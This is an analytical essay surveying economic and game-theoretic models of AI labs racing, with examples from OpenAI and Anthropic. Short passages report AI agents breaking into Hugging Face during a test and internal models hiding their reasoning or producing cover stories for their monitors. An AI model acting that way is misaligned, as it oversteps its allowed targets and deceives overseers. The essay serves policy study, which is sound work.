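# Speed versus caution in competitive AI development: when rapid iteration wins

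## What speed, caution and winning mean

Companies that develop artificial intelligence have to decide how long to examine a new system before releasing it, and how soon to start on a more powerful one. Those that move fast correct mistakes as they appear, while those that move slowly look for them before release. Makers of airliners, rockets, driverless cars and the atomic bomb have faced similar decisions. Some of those who moved fast gained a lasting advantage, and others lost to a competitor that was more careful or that came later.

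A lab choosing between speed and caution usually has a model that seems to work and a close rival. Three more months of testing would find some of the model's faults, but nobody can say in advance what share, or whether the worst would be among them. The lab can release now and let users run into the faults, or keep testing and risk the rival releasing first.

OpenAI has favored caution with one model and speed with another. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and found its worrying capabilities only after two months, according to a Financial Times report cited by TechBriefly (2025). With o3, a later model, testers got days. OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to people quoted in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A week of testing would have missed the capabilities found in GPT-4, though perhaps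 the testers of 2025 knew better where to look, which would narrow the difference. The competitive pressure has not let up. In July 2026, a single newsletter issue, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta.

### Three kinds of speed

A developer can be fast in at least three ways, and can have one without the others. One is a short iteration cycle, meaning one round of building something, trying it, seeing what fails and changing it. A team that finishes a cycle in a week gets about fifty chances a year to find and correct its mistakes, while a team that takes six months gets two. A team can run these cycles without customers, as when engineers test rocket engines to destruction on a test stand without having sold any flights.

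Early release puts a product in outsiders' hands sooner, with less testing. It can happen without rapid iteration, since a company can release early and then change nothing for years, taking the risk but learning little. In a staged release, access widens in steps, from few or weaker uses to more, with a check between steps. For example, Hiscott and colleagues note that OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted its capabilities assessed. OpenAI launched it for the public on July 9, 2026.

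Growth in capability is the rate at which a developer's best model improves, whether or not that model is public. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to insiders who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. People at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models, those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, and keep them for internal use. Some wanted to stop training new ones.

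In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to widen, for reasons that have little to do with caution. To release a model, a lab must build filters against misuse, design an interface, secure its cloud partners' systems and satisfy its lawyers. That work takes time away from using the model to build its successor, and he argues that the lab expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling what it has now. A lab that releases models slowly may therefore be developing them faster than any of its rivals.

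Patel's remedy is to require at least 90 days of public use before a model's maker may use it to build the next one. The argument is that a lab that cannot trust a model with the public should trust it even less to design other models. Part of this is open to doubt, because public release creates a danger that internal use mostly avoids. A stranger may well ask a model for help with a bioweapon, but a lab's own researchers presumably will not. Anthropic does not dispute the main point, however. A spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

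Companies can also release products frequently while their models gain little capability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, but exempt narrow product development, narrow safety work and outside access. Under such a rule, a company could ship a new product every week using a model that barely changed. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count too much as capability work than too little.

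Caution divides along the same lines, so calling a lab careful isn't very informative unless we know what it slowed down. A developer can test for longer before release, widen access in steps, or let capability grow more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked the whole industry to slow the growth of capability. This approach is called pacing, and it means that models keep improving, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

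### Three kinds of winning

People in the industry describe AI development as a race but do not agree on where it ends. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several finish lines, including artificial general intelligence, the best models, the best test scores, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees the race as a contest for market share and investors' money.

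Commercial success, the most ordinary kind of winning, means a larger market share or more revenue. The first mover is the developer that reaches a market or a capability before its rivals. A fast follower lets another developer go first, then quickly copies or improves on what it did. Market share is easier to find than profit but less reliable, so profit is the better measure where the figures exist. The first firm in a market will have the biggest share at some point whether or not it succeeds, as UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* points out, and this weakness affects much of the research on what pioneers gain.

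A developer can also win by having the most capable model. Its lead is then the time a rival would need to match what that model can do today. Which developer leads depends partly on how capability is measured. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), discusses one possible measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve science problems. A lab could therefore be ahead on loss and behind on useful work. While the best models stay unreleased, outsiders may not know who leads.

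The largest prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to stop all rivals from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano granted that a very fast jump in capability could produce such an advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs.

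*Decisive Economic Advantage* examines whether the income gap between a leader and a follower shrinks over time or grows without bound. Its author ran a model of two competing blocs under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 percent of the runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's and the gap was still widening. The share depended on how long the initial advantage lasted and how capital adjusted. That share is high, given that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. But the model leaves out third countries and alliances, and its author does not offer the results as forecasts.

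A developer can win in one of these senses and lose in another. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. That is the company's own account, but it is plausible that the best model and the best-selling one may belong to different firms. Each case below therefore needs its own measure of winning. The measure for an airliner is sales, and for the atomic bomb it is whether the first country to have one could keep others from building their own.

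### What speed gains and what it costs

Speed helps partly because users find faults that a product's makers never thought to look for. This is the reasoning behind iterative deployment, the policy of releasing AI systems early and often. Users also produce data, which can improve the next version and so attract more users. In the simulations in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, however, this loop almost never produced a runaway lead by itself.

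Customers may also stay with the product they tried first. *First mover advantage* (Lieberman, 2010), an encyclopedia entry by a UCLA strategy professor, gives the usual reasons. Buyers may have spent money adapting to the product and time learning it, be bound by a contract, or want to use what everyone else is using.

Unlike most products, a good AI model can help to build a better one. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its own systems, according to the company's account in Scientific American, but code is only part of research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, put overall progress at Anthropic at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the estimate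 ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the gain probably comes from AI doing the research. If a lead in AI ever becomes self-reinforcing, this is the most likely way. Self-reinforcing progress at the frontier played a part in 96 percent of the simulated runs that ended in a runaway lead.

But some failures are irreversible. During a test in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In September 2026, he thought such a swarm might be only six to twelve months away. That date is a guess, but the worry is harder to dismiss, because a small accident is a poor guide to the size of the next one when models are improving this fast.

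A developer that rushes can also lose its customers' trust, and the damage may spread to firms that did nothing wrong, since regulators and the public do not always distinguish between companies' products. Patel suspects that labs will hold models back partly to avoid provoking the government or the public.

Moving first also helps rivals who copy. A first mover pays to educate buyers and to find out which designs work. A fast follower can use much of that knowledge for free, as Lieberman notes, and if it enters just as the industry settles on a standard design, it can skip the expensive experiments too. AI labs evidently take the danger of being copied seriously. Anthropic removed from METR's assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Formal models of racing also describe a race to the bottom, which harms everyone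 because each side cuts precautions when the others do.

### Five questions to ask of each case

A failure is reversible if the developer can find and fix its cause, and if the harm is small enough that the developer and the public can carry on. Both conditions are necessary because a crash that engineers fully understand may still bankrupt the company, and a harmless glitch that nobody can explain may come back in a worse form.

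Short cycles help only when a team learns of a failure before it has built the next version. If a chatbot insults people, its maker will hear about it within hours. A model that hides its reasoning is much harder to catch. Mills reports that, according to researchers, the most advanced internal models have shown signs of this or have produced cover stories for the people monitoring them. A team could carry such a fault through a dozen quick cycles.

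A three-month delay before release is useful if testing in that time could find the fault. If the fault appears only among millions of users, or only in a stronger model, testing won't find it and the time is wasted. This is why Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 and makes a good deal of sense now. The models of 2023 could not yet deceive people to any real extent or act coherently in the world, so there was little to learn from studying them for longer. This view is convenient for the head of a company that kept building in the meantime, but he does consider what the extra time would be for.

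Lieberman observes that pioneers find a technological lead hard to keep where progress is rapid, because rivals have more chances to leapfrog them. This reduces the benefit of hurrying. But rapid progress also means that a developer loses more ground by waiting. If the whole field moves twice as fast as before, three months of testing set a developer back as far as six months used to.

A firm has good reason to look for its failures early when it bears the losses they cause. When the harm falls on customers, or on people who never bought anything, the firm will tend to move faster than those people would choose. Hugging Face, for example, was not a target that OpenAI's agents had been told to attack.

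## Models of a race in which everyone shares the risk

A large enough AI disaster would harm the company that caused it, its rivals and everyone else. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of AI races to see when this shared danger restrains the competitors. They often find that it restrains competitors less than the competitors themselves would like, but they disagree about whether slowing down can be in one competitor's own interest.

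### Giving up safety to win

Much of the later work starts from a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can get well ahead by cutting precautions.

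A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then lowering its safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is therefore ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), or complete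 safety if µ is at least en.

Teams might reach this point through a race to the bottom, cutting their precautions a little at a time. They stop cutting because winning is worth less as it becomes more likely to end in disaster.

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. When everyone knows every team's capability, the best team's choice depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

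With e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team case, teams that don't know any capabilities both choose a safety level of 0.75. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, so the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, also chooses 0.75, and every weaker team is less careful. When capabilities are public, the average gap between two teams is only 0.5, and a leader with a rival that close can't take many precautions without risking its lead. Ignorance makes the race safer because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting a corner would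 help it most.

Ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions in this model, but the order of the other two can change. With two teams and e and µ both at 0.5, the risk is about 78 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they know everyone's. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field.

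These results are weak support for secrecy, because each team chooses only once. A team can use what it knows about a rival to decide how much safety to give up, but it cannot see the rival slow down and then do the same.

### When rivals can watch and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once either firm is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. A pause does not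 remove the hazard immediately, because the models already built remain dangerous until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both keep exactly to the safety threshold, which is what pacing means here, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. For two equal firms that start at the threshold, with a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ above it, the value of each path per unit of current profit is:

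- racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)
- pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Both firms therefore prefer pacing together when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profits they give up by pacing. When the hazard varies with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α in growth, more than it would lose if both slowed down, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Both firms prefer pacing once the hazard passes the lower cutoff, so between the two cutoffs they can both want to pace and still end up racing.

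Fudenberg and Koh give an example with g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. They set the effective hazard at 0.9. Two equal firms would each get 0.40 from pacing and about 0.345 from racing. But a firm with a small lead gets only about 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then won't slow down. A leading firm that expects this races from the start.

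Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms each make pacing easier to sustain. Starting late makes it harder. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leading firm races even in the equilibrium that allows pacing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Pacing in the middle region also depends on each firm seeing what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly speeds up then gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can react. If the lag is too long, a firm gains by cheating and pacing collapses. The large unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic make this a practical concern. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such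 as METR working inside the lab.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps firms cooperate. The results conflict less than they seem to, because a firm that can respond to cheating can also deter it. AI companies revise their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the more realistic guide to whether labs should be open about their progress.

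### Putting numbers on the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to determine how much faster competition makes the labs go. In the model, three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but the labs also stay longer at each level.

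The three labs go faster than they would under a common rule that set one research share for all of them, for two reasons. A commercial prize rewards arriving early, even though one lab's better odds come at the expense of the others. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the other two would bear the rest of the loss.

Gan measures the combined effect by how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept the delay. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, but a racing lab requires 8.3 percent. About 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest for the prize, 0.5 from ignoring the harm to the other labs, and 0.25 from the ordinary preference for earlier profits.

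| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

In this table, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only another 39 percent of the gap. The effects of the contest and of ignoring danger multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same prize.

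Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, and then chose the contest's strength to produce that result, so much of the contest's importance follows from the assumption. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, down from 65 percent. The calibration fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because then no strength of contest makes the labs spend half their computing power on capability.

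The 69-month path also nearly halts capability research, and is worth the wait only because Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes nearly two thirds of the remaining danger at each level of capability. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down. How much developers would learn from extra time therefore matters as much as how strongly they compete.

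In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan calculates that it will not slow the race, because each lab still chooses its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still lower the risk by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the racing labs' risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent.

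Gan's most surprising result is that open source could slow the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, and the contest to get ahead would disappear. A lab's extra research would add as much to the shared danger as before, but it would bring the lab's own arrival forward by only a third as much, because the common frontier moves with the average of the three labs' research. The lab would then weigh speed against danger in the same proportion as it would under a common rule.

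Real open-source releases are very different from this. They usually come after a delay, which gives the publisher a head start, and labs keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the result does not account for what a terrorist might do with the same findings. Gan makes a good case that secrecy fuels the race, but a weak case for publishing everything.

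### More rivals, and rivals further behind

In Gan's model, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. Two labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability and face a 53 percent risk. Four labs spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among firms and also finds that having more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off as a result. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

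The number of firms also affects which policies work. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring advanced AI sooner, but can also make it safer when there are few firms, by leaving room for safety work. Limiting access to computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry.

They are fairly hopeful that if one company can credibly commit to caution, its competitors will slow down too. Gan is less hopeful. In a race among three equal labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would be worth without it. Otherwise they speed up or stay where they are. When one lab slows all the way to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same restraint would achieve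 if it bound every lab. This is substantial for one company, but it has to give up the race to achieve it.

A lab that falls behind may become more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is too far behind to win, the laggard waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard can still win, it deploys early, and the danger falls if it catches up. Whether a large lead makes a race safer depends on how hostile the rivals are.

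Stafford and colleagues also show that a safer technology can lead to a more dangerous race. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster each time. Just above 17 percent, the laggard can hold back, so an improvement that lowers the risk from slightly above that level to slightly below it makes a disaster more likely overall. Gan finds a similar but milder effect. When safety research becomes more productive, the racing labs speed up, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

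### Whether it is rational to race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated program. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Let x be the chance that a country on the normal program beats one that accelerates. If its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. Caution can therefore serve a country's own interest only if c is larger than that gain.

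Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so the gain is 1.6. If c is smaller than 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by accelerating, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, mutual caution is stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival is already accelerating loses c whatever it does, and it can improve its odds by accelerating too.

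Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that that last situation is the one that matters, because the race has already begun. A player faces the same expected loss from ruin whether it deploys first or waits, so the loss cancels out when it compares the two options. Suppose that deployment costs 1, has an even chance of working, and gives the winner the whole prize. A player will then deploy once the prize is worth more than 2, however terrible a failure would be. If ruin means a loss of 10 for each side, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between those figures a "suicide region", and it widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because the threshold for deploying stays at 2.

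Tan's result holds only if waiting does not reduce the chance of ruin. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does not assume this, and finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In its model, the winning state has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI if it raced, and none if it paused to work on safety. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can, so even one state's pause removes some of the danger.

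For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. If the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, there are two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both pause, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races. They base the 15 percent assumption on surveys of experts, and changing it would change the thresholds.

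A laggard may race even when the leader pauses. Suppose one state would win nine times out of ten on equal terms, and losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. By the same formulas, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to win.

These disagreements depend largely on whether one competitor can make the world safer by slowing down alone. Tan assumes that it cannot, and in the RAND model a single accelerating country brings the full harm on both. In Gan's model one lab's restraint does reduce the risk, but that lab would still gain by speeding up again. A lab can therefore be better off speeding up even when its restraint would make everyone safer, unless the prize is small or the expected catastrophe is very large.

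### Assumptions that could change the results

Most of these models assume that the race ends when one lab wins. In practice the loser can go on to build its own AI, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, and may benefit from what the winner learned. Abraham and colleagues note that an advantage to coming second would change the whole game. By Gan's numbers, if a head start counted for half as much in winning the prize, the racing labs would take 29 months and face a 49 percent risk of catastrophe. The race would therefore be safer if labs believed that a lead in AI does not last, even if they turned out to be wrong.

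The models also mostly treat competitors as selfish. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and note that firms that cared about the wider harm would find it easier to pace. But a developer that thinks its own AI would be safer than a rival's has an extra reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe the developer fears. In the example above, where a developer loses 1 by deploying and 10 if ruin occurs, one that gives its own AI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 percent would deploy even for a prize worth nothing. The people most worried about AI could therefore race the hardest if they also distrust their competitors.

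For rapid iteration, the most important assumption in these models is that speed always reduces safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer gains exactly one unit of progress for each unit of safety it gives up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. But if researchers learn to control strong models mainly by working with them, a pause also slows progress on safety, as Amodei's 2023 view implies. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a developer that rushes could even lose its lead, if it causes small accidents and provokes a public backlash.

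In these models, safety improves with time or spending, and a disaster ends the race. No developer has a small accident, finds the cause and builds a better system. These assumptions are reasonable for a failure that nobody could recover from, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, but they poorly describe a chatbot that insults people or a rocket that explodes on a test stand.

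## Models of when to release a product that may be unsafe

Most racing models are about research, where competitors choose how fast to build something that doesn't exist yet. A company with a finished product that may be unsafe must instead decide when to release it. Releasing the product earns money and shows whether it is safe. The company can also wait, either to test the product privately or to see what happens when a rival releases something similar. A rival can therefore give the company reason to release sooner or to wait.

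### Releasing now or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the release decision over two periods. A product is unsafe with probability λ. With no competitor, a safe product earns its maker 1 per period. An unsafe one causes a disaster in which its maker loses L and society may lose much more. A firm that releases in the first period learns by the end of that period whether the product is safe, and withdraws it if it is not. A firm that waits runs a private test, which catches an unsafe product with probability β and never flags a safe one.

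Suppose there is only one firm, L is 1, λ is 0.55 and both periods count equally. Releasing at once is worth 2 × 0.45 − 0.55, or 0.35. Waiting for a perfect test is worth 0.45, because the firm gives up one period's profit but avoids any disaster. But if the test catches fewer than about 82 percent of unsafe products, the firm does better to release at once. A private test has to be very good to be the better choice, because release is itself a perfect test in this model and also brings in revenue if the product is safe.

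Adding a second firm introduces a first-mover advantage. A firm that releases a safe product alone keeps a share k of the market, more than half, after its rival enters. The two products may have the same faults, because companies build AI systems in similar ways. Choi and colleagues represent this with a correlation ρ between the products' risks. The risks are independent when ρ is 0, and the products are either both safe or both unsafe when ρ is 1.

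Take the same numbers with a perfect test and a correlation of 1. If both firms release, each has half the market. Each loses 0.05 on average in the first period and gains 0.225 in the second, since they continue only if the products are safe. If both wait, they skip the loss and keep the 0.225. The formulas give one firm these payoffs:

| Share the first firm keeps | Both release | It releases alone | It waits, rival releases | Both wait | Result |
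|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.090 | 0.225 | Both release |
| 65% | 0.175 | 0.193 | 0.158 | 0.225 | Both release or both wait |
| 55% | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.203 | 0.225 | Both wait |

At 80 percent, each firm does better by releasing, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. At 65 percent, each firm prefers to do what its rival does, so both waiting and both releasing are equilibria. If its rival releases, a firm that waits loses customers for good. Choi and colleagues call the equilibrium in which both release a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". A credible promise to wait could prevent the race at 65 percent, but not at 80 percent, where each firm would gain by breaking its promise.

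### Too early and too late

Competition can also make firms wait too long. Suppose that λ is 0.6, the test catches 75 percent of unsafe products and the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market. The faults are still identical, so either firm can learn everything about its own product by watching the other's. A firm that releases alone gets 0.04, while its rival waits, learns from that release and gets 0.16. Both therefore wait and get about 0.07 each, although they would have got 0.10 each if both had released.

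Whether firms can err by releasing too early or by waiting too long depends on the quality of their tests and the size of the first-mover advantage. Under Choi and colleagues' formulas, with identical faults, L = 1 and equally weighted periods, the dividing line is a test that catches √(1/2k) of unsafe products, where k is the share of the market the first firm keeps. That is 91 percent if the first firm keeps 60 percent of the market, and 79 percent if it keeps 80 percent. With worse tests, firms can wait too long. With better tests, they can release too early, because they have little to learn from their rivals and a lot to gain by going first.

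The level of risk matters too. If a product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, early release can be a dominant mistake only if the first firm keeps more than 75 percent of the market. Below that share, firms are more likely to err by waiting too long, although fear of missing out can still start a race. If the risk exceeds about 73 percent, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. These percentages are high because L is only 1. If the liability were nine times the profit from a safe product, a 10 percent risk would be enough to make a single period of untested sales unprofitable.

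Correlation between the products' risks can make firms more prone to release too early or to wait too long. It makes it more likely that both products are safe, in which case the firm that released first has the advantage. It also makes a rival's release more informative, which increases the value of waiting. But even if the risks are independent, a firm can have a reason to wait when the first-mover advantage is small, because the rival's product may well fail and leave the whole market to the firm that waited.

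Choi and colleagues use the firms' combined profits to judge whether a release is too early or too late, so waiting "too long" may be good for everyone else. In the example where both firms wait, early release is better under their welfare formulas only if the total harm from an unsafe product is less than about 1.2 times the total benefit of a safe one per period. The firms' reluctance is therefore welcome when the product could cause a catastrophe. Making a firm pay for more of the harm brings its interests closer to society's, but two firms may still race for the larger share.

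### How fast everyone else should adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. If disaster strikes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that disaster is about to strike, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times what it would then lose. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so adoption should start with the least dangerous sectors and spread gradually.

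In one example, there is a 20 percent chance that a new technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot go back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 percent by Bayes' rule. If the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

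A more capable technology should spread more slowly because it could do more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This case for slower adoption holds only when the damage would be large. If the technology would still produce more than it destroyed, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

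The 40- and 60-year figures are poor guides to actual policy. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters have almost nothing to gain. More importantly, the example assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes that assumption. (Gans and Gan, whose model of three racing labs appears above, are different people.) In this model, a planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods, and wider use makes any harm more likely to show.

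Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally weighted periods, but has a 35 percent chance of also doing harm of 3 per period. The expected value is −0.05 per period, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt it. If the planner can learn from use and then stop, full adoption is worth 0.60, because the expected loss of 0.05 in the first period is followed by a 65 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption loses 0.10, and the planner does best to start by adopting a little under half.

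That partial step follows from the value of what can be learned from early use, which is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the economy that adopts first. The value is zero if nobody adopts, because there is no use to learn from, and also if everybody does, because nobody can then act on what they learn. The same reasoning leads a more optimistic planner to adopt more slowly. At a 30 percent chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt fully, but one who can learn from irreversible use should start with somewhat more than half of the economy.

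Gans compares first-period adoption with what the planner would choose if learning were impossible:

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| People learn in the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

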